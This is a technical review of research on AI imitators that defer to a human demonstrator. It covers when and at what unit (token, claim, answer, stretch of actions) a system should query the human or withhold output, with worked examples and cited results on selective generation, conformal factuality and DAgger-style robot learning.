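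When the imitator is considering many models, as in the search for a discount threshold, an answer is most informative if it divides them evenly. An answer that contradicts one model in a million leaves the weights almost unchanged, however long the answer is.

### One draw from a habit

When a person's choices vary, one answer is a single sample of what she might choose, and it does not make the alternative wrong. If the representative answers "40", she may still quote 45 to the next nine clients. An imitator that treated her latest answer as a rule would give every client a discount until it asked again.

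Suppose the imitator has to determine whether she gives the discount one time in ten or one time in two, and the true rate is one in ten. Each "45" favours the correct model by only 1.8 to 1, and each "40" counts against it by 5 to 1. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 13 answers on average. Asking her for the rate would be quicker, but Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator in their travel agency works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities she uses.

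If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, one answer tells the imitator what she will do there every time, and the imitator can rule out every model that predicted a different choice. Li and Zhang rely on this when they discard all policies that contradict a demonstration. Doing the same with the representative would be a mistake, because one unusual discount would eliminate a model that was nearly always right about her.

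Data on how people continue sentences suggest that an imitator may need many human answers to learn a habit. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used a collection in which about 40 people each added one word to each of 2,687 passages cut off partway. They split the answers for each passage into two groups and compared them. The total variation distance between the groups averaged 0.42, although both came from the same pool of people answering the same question. About 20 answers were therefore too few to describe how the pool as a whole would continue a passage.

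Collecting more answers to the same query improves the imitator's estimate slowly. A word that one person in a hundred would write will be missing from a set of 40 answers about two times in three. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) presents evidence that the coarseness of such tallies is one reason why language models' probabilities predict reading effort better than the tallies do. One person's answers probably vary less than those of 40 people, but nobody would answer the same query even 20 times. The imitator therefore has to combine answers from many different prefixes, which it can do only if its models represent how her choices in one email relate to her choices in another.

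### Her words or the imitator's

A complete email shows how the representative continues her own words, but not how she would continue the imitator's. Suppose the imitator has opened a draft by promising "a special rate", a phrase she uses in one email out of a thousand. If two models disagree only about what she writes after that phrase, a complete email from her provides, on average, one-thousandth as much evidence for choosing between them as a query at that point. In Li and Zhang's cliff-edge task, the expert never enters the rest area, so a complete demonstration provides no evidence about what the expert would do there.

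This matters less for a conservative imitator that seldom defers and whose models include the correct model of the human, because it can't produce any opening much more often than she would. It will reach openings unlike hers mainly when none of its models of her is correct, which is likely with a real person.

She may also treat the imitator's words differently from her own. If the imitator has made a promise she wouldn't have made, she might use her answer to take it back. The strongest guarantees of Cohen and colleagues assume she doesn't treat the two differently. Asking her for a single token makes this assumption easier to satisfy, since she has little room to correct what came before, but she may then type a word she doesn't endorse.

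### Can people answer one token at a time?

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison of people and language models at predicting tokens. Players on a website read a random stretch of web text and guessed the most likely next token. After each guess, they saw the true token and guessed the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

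Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap. It shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, though this filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that the models' overall win may be due to their storing more general knowledge.

In a second game, players saw a prompt and two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one from GPT-2, a small language model. They estimated how likely the first token was to be the original by choosing one of eleven values from 1 to 99 per cent. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people were worse than GPT-2 at giving calibrated estimates, which match how often things turn out to be true. Some players found the scoring hard to follow, so the result may understate what people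 can do.

Players in both games had to guess what a stranger had written, often on a subject they knew nothing about, whereas the representative only has to decide what to write herself. Shlegeris and colleagues also note that a coherent writer needs to find only one plausible token, while a model must spread its probability over all of them. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that people can't supply tokens. The second game is more relevant, because it suggests that asking the representative how likely she is to write "45" would work worse than letting her write it.

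The answer also depends on how the request is worded. The first game asked for the most likely token. If the representative answered that question about herself, she would say "45" every time, because it is her most common choice, and the imitator would predict that she never gives discounts. The imitator needs to ask instead what she would write to this client today.

### Typed characters and tokens

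People can supply a word on request, as the volunteers in Ilia and Aziz's data did, but they type characters, while a model processes text as tokens. If a person stops typing in the middle of what would normally be one token, the model continues from a position that was rare in its training data. Researchers call this the prompt boundary problem or the partial token problem.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of the text "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but a small Llama model gives it a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" was always a single token, so the token sequence "process", "in" was never followed by "g".

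English writers mostly avoid stopping partway through a token by stopping at the end of a word, because tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it. If the representative types "45" and hands the draft back, the imitator can continue with " dollars", which includes the space. If she types "45" and a space, she has already typed the first character of that token. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14 to 25 per cent of its word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In program code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for most tokenizers.

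To measure the damage, they asked models to repeat a given text and supplied the beginning of the answer. Qwen3-32B continued Chinese text correctly 94 per cent of the time when that beginning ended at a token boundary, but 15 per cent of the time when it ended at a natural boundary inside a token. For code, the rate fell from 88 to 5 per cent. Larger models did no better than small ones.

The same mismatch can distort the evidence in an answer. Xu and colleagues computed the probability of "natural language processing" twice, once with the usual tokens and once with the token break that a typed prefix would force. The second probability was about 30 million times smaller, although the text was the same. An imitator that scored the representative's typing this way could greatly change the odds between its models because of where she paused. If all the models shared a tokenizer, some of the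 distortion would cancel, but not necessarily all of it.

Token healing is a simple repair that removes the last token of the typed text and has the model write it again, allowing only continuations that match the removed letters. Removing one token is not always enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of "Hello, worl", which GPT-2 turns into "Hello, worlwide" even after healing. ByteSampler, the method of *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), considers every valid sequence of tokens that covers the typed text. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it brought accuracy to 100 per cent for Chinese, German and code, and needed about one extra run of the model. The mismatch therefore doesn't rule out token-level deferral, though it does require careful implementation.

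### Answers from someone who is not in control

A short answer can also be unreliable because the person gives it without doing the task. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. In one condition, they drove the arm with a game controller. In the other, after some initial driving, they watched half-speed videos of the robot's attempts and used a mouse to mark what it should have done at each moment. With 60 demonstrations each, policies trained on driving succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and policies trained partly on the marked videos succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

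The difference could have arisen because the robot's own attempts led into awkward positions, where the right move was harder to learn, and the labels may also have been poor. To check the labels, the researchers had five of the participants drive the arm and then label the same runs with the mouse, trying to match what they had just done. The correlation between the two sets of controls was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. Even for the same person in the same situation, then, the labels did not reliably show what that person did when driving. Part of the mismatch may come from the mouse, and five people is a small sample.

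In simulations with a computed supervisor, which has no such difficulty, the two ways of collecting labels worked equally well if the learner was flexible enough, but labelling the robot's own attempts worked better for simple linear learners.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why the quality of labels might fall. Drivers steer by feeling how the car responds. If a driver's steering only produces labels and never moves the car, she feels no response. If control switches at random between her and the imitator from moment to moment, as in some versions of DAgger, the car responds to only some of her movements. This feels like a delay in the steering, and people tend to overcorrect for it.

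Their remedy is to let the human take over when she sees danger and keep control until she chooses to hand it back. The system learns only from those stretches. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained this way never collided or left the road, while DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once. The first policy's steering was also 21 per cent closer to the human's by one statistical measure. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little driving data for firm conclusions, and they didn't separately test their hypothesis about the delay.

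Labels given out of context can make an imitator overconfident. Suppose four in ten of a person's out-of-context answers are no better than coin tosses. An answer that would otherwise shift the odds by 9 to 1 should then shift them by only 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8 to 1. An imitator that still multiplies the odds by 9 will drop models too soon, possibly including the correct one.

A continuous task such as driving therefore favours handing over a stretch of actions, even when the doubt concerns a single moment. Handing over a single step is easier in writing, because the draft doesn't change while the representative reads it and the word she types goes into the text exactly as typed.

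### Supplying, correcting and approving

Everything so far assumes that the human supplies the output without seeing the imitator's proposal. Many systems instead show her a draft to correct or approve. Her response then shows mainly what she will accept, and people often accept drafts they would not have written.

In the earlier example, two models give "45" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but now the draft already says "45". If the first model is right, she would let it stand 99 per cent of the time. If the second is right, she usually quotes 40 but would still let 45 stand 80 per cent of the time, because it is a reasonable price and she is busy. These acceptance rates are invented, but they show that her letting "45" stand can be much weaker evidence for the first model than her writing it herself.

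| What she does | What it shows | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Types "45" into a gap | What she would write here today | 9 to 1 for the first model |
| Approves a draft with "45" | She can accept 45 | 1.2 to 1 for the first model |
| Changes "45" to "40" | She would not accept 45 and wants 40 | 20 to 1 for the second model |

If the first model is right, the imitator needs about 25 of these approvals or corrections to reach odds of 100 to 1, but only two or three answers that she writes from scratch. She rarely corrects a draft, so a correction is informative, but an approval is weak evidence because she would have given it anyway. If the imitator treats approved text as text she wrote herself, three approved drafts of "45" would shift the odds by 729 to 1 towards "she nearly always quotes 45", even if she would have given all three clients a discount. The imitator would then draft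 "45" more often, collect more approvals and misread those too.

Studies of writing and annotation support the assumption that people let drafts stand. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers changed their planned analysis. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that authors who did not know where an abstract came from changed about 63 fewer characters if an AI had written it than if a person had. But authors with doctorates edited the AI's abstracts more heavily, so how much evidence an unchanged sentence provides depends on who reviewed it.

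Suggestions also influence people who are labelling someone else's text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared annotators who saw a language model's suggested labels with annotators who didn't. When at least three of five annotators had to agree on a label, those who saw suggestions chose 81 to 87 per cent of the model's labels, a much larger share than the unaided group. Some of the suggestions may have been good labels that the annotators would have missed. But an imitator is meant to learn what people would choose without its suggestions, and that can't be determined from answers given after seeing them.

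With robots, the timing of a correction can also be misleading. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 timesteps in all. People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress for a stretch, not at the moment of a bad action. On average, the robot's actions were about equally good when people took over and when they did not. The mistake could therefore have been many timesteps earlier, in actions the human had let pass.

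The corrections were also worse than the same kind of action in full demonstrations, and they often followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections to guide the robot's exploration instead of treating them as the right answer. That suits a robot with a task to complete, but an imitator has no separate measure of success, so nothing else in its training will reveal that it has misread a correction.

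Some methods also learn from the absence of a correction. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes Expert Intervention Learning, which takes a stretch without intervention to mean that the human found the driving acceptable. *MILE* (2025) also models how people decide whether to step in, so that the learner can estimate how strongly a lack of intervention indicates approval. An imitator could do the same with approvals by estimating acceptance rates like those in the table, but it would first need to know what the person writes when she has no draft to look at. The simplest way to find out is to leave the doubtful price blank in some drafts and let her fill it in.

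## What happens when language models withhold words, claims or whole answers?

Much of the evidence on withholding output comes from systems that do not imitate any particular person. In selective generation, a language model answers a factual question and the system withholds whatever is likely to be wrong. The system gives each piece of output a confidence score and withholds any piece that scores below a threshold. Coverage is the share of output that the system gives, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets four of them wrong, its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 5 per cent.

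Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the score helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With a useless score, the system withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, so it answers less often but the same share of its answers are wrong. Researchers often plot risk against coverage for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (smaller is better).

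### Correct or faithful

Nearly all of this work measures factual errors rather than departures from what a particular human would have written, so an imitator scores badly when it faithfully repeats the sales representative's mistakes.

The statistical methods also apply to imitators, because they need only a yes-or-no label for each output, whatever the label means. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) lets the user choose the criterion for an acceptable answer, so a designer could use "the representative would have written this" instead of "this is true".

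Getting such labels is harder. One option is to compare the imitator's draft with what she actually wrote to the same client. If she quotes 45 dollars nine times in ten, an imitator that always writes 45 will differ from her in 10 per cent of emails, while one that gives discounts as often as she does will differ in 18 per cent, because its discounts rarely go to the same clients as hers. A threshold set with this label would favour the less faithful imitator. The other option is to ask whether she would accept the draft, but people accept many drafts that they would not have written.

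A limit on selective risk is also a limit on an average, so with a limit of 5 per cent, all of the permitted errors could be disasters. Consensus sampling protects against this differently, by keeping disasters rare as long as they are rare in the safe models' outputs.

### Ten claims, two of them doubtful

Suppose the imitator's email makes ten claims about the licence, each ten tokens long. Eight are certainly right. The other two, the fifth and the ninth, each depend on one doubtful token, such as the price, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. A vaguer version of either claim would be right 95 per cent of the time but carry half the information.

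| What the system withholds | Coverage | Expected errors | Chance of any error | Tokens a human writes if the system defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.8 | 64% | 0 |
| The two doubtful tokens | 80% of claims, 98% of tokens | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The two doubtful claims | 80% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Half the detail of each doubtful claim | 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 0 |
| Everything from the fifth claim on | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
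| The whole answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the system withholds nothing, its selective risk is 8 per cent by claim and 64 per cent by answer. The risk by answer falls to 40 per cent if both doubtful claims rest on the same fact. A system that can only accept or reject whole answers must either send the client two doubtful claims (the first row) or throw away eight good ones (the last row).

Withholding single tokens preserves the most text, but a client can't use a sentence with a blank where the price should be. Tokens are therefore a sensible unit for deferral, where someone fills the blank, but a poor one for abstention, where it stays empty. This may be why most work on withholding parts of an answer withholds claims instead.

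### Scoring a whole answer

The probability that a model assigns to a text is a poor guide to whether the text is right, though it is the most obvious confidence score. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The right answer is "They will be digested and pass through you", and a wrong one is "You will die". If the model gave every word a probability of one half, the wrong answer would score 32 times as high because it is five words shorter. Averaging over the length removes this penalty, but the score still measures how predictable the wording is, and a popular misconception can be very predictable.

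Earlier research had found that language models gave much more reliable probabilities when they had to pick a letter in a multiple-choice test. Ren and colleagues therefore turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. They had the model write four answers, labelled them A to D, asked it which was correct, and used the probability of the letter, a single token, as the score. In a second version, they showed the model one answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

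The first version had several faults. The score changed with the order of the answers, so the researchers shuffled the answers and averaged the scores. If two answers were right, they split the probability. If all four were wrong, the model still had to choose one, so the researchers added "none of the above" as an option. Their combined method used the letters to choose an answer, scored that answer with the yes-or-no question, and subtracted the probability of "none of the above" from that score.

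They tested the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. Random scores would give 50 per cent. With Google's PaLM 2, scoring answers by the probability of the whole text gave only 40 per cent, so wrong answers scored higher than right ones more often than not. The combined method reached 75 per cent. The gain was smaller with OpenAI's GPT-3, from about 40 to 52 per cent, using a version of the method without "none of the above".

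These models are several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still relevant because it separates the unit of scoring from the unit of withholding. The score comes from a single token, and the system uses it to accept or withhold the whole answer. An imitator could similarly estimate whether the representative would have sent a draft, though Ren and colleagues tested truthfulness and summary quality, not resemblance to a person.

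### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Even a good score doesn't determine where to put the threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that a score can rank errors well without certifying the error rate of the accepted answers. Dong and Shinnou's method, CIC, supplies that certificate in three steps:

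1. Collect a calibration set of answers, each with a score and a label for right or wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the errors among the answers it would accept, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for bad luck in the sample.
3. Use the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this upper limit below the target. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

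Suppose there are 20 candidate thresholds, and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails. At one threshold, 500 calibration answers pass and ten of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 2 per cent. The simpler of the paper's two formulas, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives an upper limit of 9.7 per cent. The other, the Clopper–Pearson formula, is exact for such counts and gives about 4.5 per cent. If the target is 5 per cent, the designer can use this threshold only with the second formula.

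The theorem requires the designer to fix the candidate thresholds in advance and to divide the permitted chance of failure among them. The paper's pseudocode instead tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and uses the full chance of failure each time, so the theorem does not cover a system built from the pseudocode.

The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration set. An imitator that learns from each answer changes its own drafts, which breaks this assumption, so the designer would have to recalibrate as the imitator learns.

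### Deleting claims

A long answer usually mixes sound claims with doubtful ones, so researchers began to filter individual claims. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) have GPT-4 split its own answer into short claims. GPT-4 then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that repeat it. The system deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new text.

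The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a technique that turns past scores into a guarantee about the next case. For each answer in a calibration set, the researchers find the safe threshold, which is the lowest one where all remaining claims are correct at that threshold and every higher one. With 99 answers and a target of 90 per cent, they sort the 99 safe thresholds and use the 90th smallest. If the next answer is drawn from the same source, its safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

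The system removes individual claims, but its guarantee covers the whole response by limiting the chance that any remaining claim is wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto contrast this with methods that give each token a set of likely alternatives, whose token-level guarantees don't convert into a guarantee for the whole sequence.

They checked 50 answers by hand for each of three tasks. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25 to 80 per cent when the system deleted about half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting only a tenth gave a similar gain. With so few calibration answers, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the data, so a system designed to reach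 80 per cent might easily reach only 70.

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, and this can make the guarantee nearly worthless. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied the method to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. With a target of 95 per cent, 97.2 per cent of responses contained no unsupported claim, but only 10.8 per cent contained any claims at all. Empty responses account for 89.2 of the 97.2 points, so only 8 points come from responses that made claims. This means that about a quarter of the non-empty responses contained an unsupported claim.

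The result was much better on easier questions with a newer model. In another test at the same target, reported in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna still answered 51 per cent of the trivia questions, and 96 per cent of those answers were fully supported. A designer who wants a guarantee about the answers people read needs the share of given answers that are fully supported, but the original theorem puts no limit on it.

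Like CIC, the method depends on future cases resembling past ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists ways this can fail, including differently worded questions and a change of language model.

### Making claims less specific

Deleting a claim removes all its details, even if only one was in doubt. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which removes only the doubtful detail. If a model has low confidence in the day the aviator Amelia Earhart was born but high confidence in the month, it can write "July 1897" instead of "July 24, 1897".

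Their system splits an answer into claims and has the model state its confidence in each. For every claim below the confidence threshold, the model writes a series of less and less specific versions, the last of which is empty. It scores these too, and the system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold. Finally, the model joins the chosen claims into a readable text.

To measure coverage, the researchers needed to know how much information a vaguer claim retains. They used the number of people or things that fit it:

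information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70 per cent of the information.

The tests covered five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. An automated fact-checker looked up each claim on Wikipedia. In all ten combinations of model and test, making claims vaguer gave a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than deleting them. The average improvement was 21 per cent for biographies and 13 per cent for the other questions. The largest was 35.6 per cent, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

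Much of that gain seems to come from rewriting claims rather than from the ordered series of versions. Goren and colleagues' method had an average advantage of only 7 to 8 per cent over one that simply told the model to revise each doubtful claim, and in one of the ten cases it had none. The measure of coverage also favours rewriting to some extent, because it counts every retained fact whether or not the reader wanted it. In a separate comparison, human judges and language models generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though the margin varied by model.

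In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme treat abstention as the extreme case of vagueness. "I don't know" can't be wrong because it is compatible with every possibility. In their example, a model that is unsure which of several American cities is the largest can answer "a coastal city". They use a calibration set to determine how vague answers must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

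Vague answers suit an imitator less well than a source of facts. "Our licences start at under 50 dollars" may be true, but if the representative always gives an exact price, she would not have written it. The imitator would avoid the risk of getting her price wrong, but it would be fairly certain to depart from her style. It should be vague only if she sometimes is, and otherwise ask her for the price.

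### Claims in the work of agents

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents, whose reports often feed into further steps. Their system keeps each claim, replaces it with one vaguer version or omits it. They compared it with other policies on drafts that GPT-5.4 had written for 2,280 prompts, containing 11,705 claims in total. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the precision figures they report.

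| Policy | Claims given | Detail kept | Unsupported claims given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 100% | About 900 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 63% | About 130 |
| Delete claims | 10,823 | 92% | About 130 |
| Keep, make vaguer or omit | 11,085 | 94% | About 150 |

Withholding whole answers and deleting individual claims let through about the same number of unsupported claims, but withholding answers removed 37 per cent of the content, while deleting claims removed only 8 per cent. This comparison is the most direct measurement of how the choice of unit affects the amount of content lost.

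The vaguer versions added little by comparison. With them, the system gave about 260 more claims than it did with deletion, and about 17 more unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues rank the policies by a score that adds one point for a supported claim in full detail and subtracts one for an unsupported claim. The vaguer versions score 0.913 and deletion scores 0.902. At the thresholds they used, deletion would score higher if an unsupported claim did more than about nine times as much harm as a supported one does good, which could easily be true of an agent that acts on its own reports.

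### Stopping partway

All the methods so far wait for a complete draft. A system can also stop while the model is still writing, which saves the time and computation that a doomed answer would have used. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat stopping as one more action that the model can take at every token. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, which represents the worth of whatever happens next, such as a human expert taking over. The rule is

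stop if V(prefix) < r,

where V is the expected reward from writing on to the end. With these rewards, V is simply the probability that the finished answer will be correct. If r is 0.3, the system stops as soon as that probability drops below 30 per cent.

Nobody knows V exactly, so the researchers trained a small neural network to estimate it from the language model's internal activations. They had the model finish many solutions, checked each final answer, and gave every prefix of a solution the same label as the whole. The small network adds very little computation per token.

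If V were known exactly, the rule would do at least as well as never stopping or applying the same threshold once, before writing begins. It may do worse than a rule that checks once at a fixed later point, because a solution that seems hopeless after 50 tokens may have recovered by the 100th. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well when such recovery is impossible.

A reliable check at the end would score even higher on this measure. Suppose V is 0.4 and r is 0.5. Stopping now earns 0.5. Finishing the solution, checking it and withholding it if it's wrong would earn 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. The rule stops anyway because it compares stopping now with never stopping. Its advantage over a final check is therefore that it saves computation. The experiments compare it only with decisions made before writing or at a fixed early point.

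The new rule did well in those comparisons, which used two fairly small models on school mathematics and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 16 per cent of the competition problems. When each method could withhold 90 per cent of its answers, 64 per cent of the remaining answers were correct under the new rule, compared with 34 per cent under the best method that decided beforehand and 33 per cent under the best that decided after 100 tokens. With a Qwen model that solved 43 per cent of them, the figures were 91, 69 and 75 per cent. Deciding beforehand still saved the most computation. The new rule achieved 63 to 86 per cent of that saving at 10 per cent abstention, and 92 to 95 per cent at 90 per cent abstention.

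The reward can be something other than correctness, such as avoiding toxicity. In a test with prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, the rule removed all toxic responses by withholding 30 per cent of responses, while the best alternative had to withhold 60 per cent. An imitator could also use resemblance to the demonstrator as the reward, if someone could label finished texts for that resemblance.

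Here the system decides at every token whether to stop, but when it stops, it withholds the whole answer. If it instead handed over to a human at that point, the text so far would probably already contain the mistake, because V drops once an error has made failure likely, which may be many tokens later. She might have to go back and find the error, or start again.

### Many chances to stop by mistake

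Checking every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. *LEMON* (2026) describes a monitor that shows the user each token as soon as it passes and halts at the first one that fails. If the monitor wrongly rejects one good token in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, users will see 61 per cent of good 500-token texts in full.

To control this, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, set the threshold for the whole text at once. They wanted to stop models from reasoning at length about questions that can't be answered because information is missing. While reasoning, models often note that information is missing but answer anyway. They compiled 102 such phrases, such as "impossible to determine", and their system counts them as the model writes.

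Every 250 tokens, the system divides the number of these phrases by the number of tokens so far. To set the threshold for stopping, the researchers ran the model on ordinary, answerable problems and recorded the highest value that each piece of reasoning reached. They chose a threshold that only a small share of these maxima exceeded. Because each maximum covers every check in a text, this limits the chance of a false stop anywhere in the text. The guarantee holds if new answerable questions resemble the calibration problems. A second rule, based on the typical gaps between these phrases, relies on an approximation and has no exact guarantee.

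On average across 12 models, the first rule stopped the models on 49 to 75 per cent of unanswerable questions in four mathematics tests and cut the tokens used on those questions by 41 to 70 per cent. It wrongly stopped them on 3 to 6 per cent of answerable questions, even though most of the tests differed from the calibration problems. Telling the models to answer only when confident had almost no effect on most of the tests.

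Xie and colleagues also tried detecting unanswerable questions from the models' internal activations. This caught more of them, but for two 14-billion-parameter models it wrongly stopped 31 to 41 per cent of answerable questions on the two tests least like the calibration problems. The network used by Davidov and colleagues also reads internal activations but transferred well between their two sets of problems, so not every such detector has this weakness. The weakness is still a reason to recalibrate when the type of problem changes.

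This rule guarantees a limit on interruptions of good answers, whereas CIC limits the wrong answers that get through. For an imitator, a needless interruption is a needless query, so a designer who worries about wearing out the demonstrator would want both guarantees.

### When claims depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time assumes that each can be judged and read alone. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* that this assumption fails for reasoning. In their example, a model calculates the slope of a line in two ways, then writes an equation introduced by "Setting these equal gives". The filter deletes the second calculation but keeps the sentence that refers to it, so the reader can't follow the argument even though every remaining claim is true.

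Their remedy is a graph, generated by GPT-4o, that shows which claims depend on which others. When the system removes a claim, it also removes everything that depends on it. They choose the threshold by the same conformal method, but count an answer as correct only if each step follows from the ones before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 90 per cent of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and the system kept nearly 80 per cent of the claims.

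Coherent fragments were also a better starting point when the researchers gave filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With the strictest filter they tested, the error rate fell from 28 per cent to 10 per cent when the fragments were coherent, but only to 26 per cent when the filter had judged claims separately.

GPT-4o struggled to draw the graph for long solutions, and the graphs made no sense for biographies, since someone's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession. Removing dependent claims also lowers coverage. If the sixth and seventh claims in the ten-claim email explain the doubtful price in the fifth, deleting the price means deleting them too, and coverage falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

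Sometimes one claim depends on another only because of its wording, and a system can fix this without deleting anything. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a system splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into two claims, and the second begins "He received the Nobel Prize". Nobody can check that claim on its own until the system replaces "He" with the name. Replacing the pronoun doesn't help when one claim is the reason for another.

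Making a claim vaguer does less damage than deleting it, because later claims can still refer to it. Goren and colleagues report that their method mostly preserved these links between claims. But a vague claim may be too weak to support what follows. For example, "The licence costs less than 50 dollars" can't justify a total of 900 dollars for 20 seats.

When the imitator defers, a human supplies the missing claim, so nothing that depends on it has to be removed. But if the imitator asks only after drafting the whole email, the system needs something like the graph to find every sentence that depends on a price the representative has changed.

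## Should an acting system ask before each action, for a stretch of actions, or once per task?

A language model can leave out a doubtful claim and finish its answer, but a self-driving car that is unsure how to take a bend still has to get around it. Someone has to supply each action the system withholds, often within seconds. Robotics researchers therefore had to decide when a human should take over and for how long.

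### A test before every action

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one neural network to imitate a demonstrator driving in a racing simulator and a second to predict the imitator's errors. Their method, SafeDAgger, runs the second network at every timestep. If it predicts that the imitator's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold, the demonstrator steers for that timestep. The threshold was 0.05 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the difference exceeded it in about a fifth of the training examples.

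The demonstrator was a computer program that knew where every car was. After ordinary behaviour cloning, the imitator drove perfectly as long as the program took over for 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. After Zhang and Cho retrained it three times, adding only examples that the second network had flagged, it could drive perfectly without help.

The simulator ran at 30 timesteps a second, so 7 per cent is about two actions a second. A program can supply these one at a time, but a human driver could not if they were scattered. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted errors one second ahead, which would give a human a little warning, and its results were similar.

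Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argued that a single error threshold is too strict when the system is far from danger and too lax when it is close to a wall. They added a second test, which trains several networks on the same demonstrations and uses the variance of their proposed actions to measure the imitator's uncertainty. The imitator acts only if this variance is low and the average proposal is close to the demonstrator's action.

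The second condition requires the demonstrator to choose an action at every timestep, whether or not it takes effect. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that, as a result, nobody has to wait while a human decides what to do. But the demonstrator does no less work, so an imitator meant to spare her effort can use only the doubt test.

The doubt test worked better than the error test when Menda and colleagues tried each alone. On a simulated pendulum, they let the imitator act in the same share of states under each test. Under the doubt test it acted in states near the demonstrations, while under the error test it also acted in scattered states where it agreed with the demonstrator by chance. On a harder task with a simulated running body, the doubt test produced a better imitator for the same loss of joint performance.

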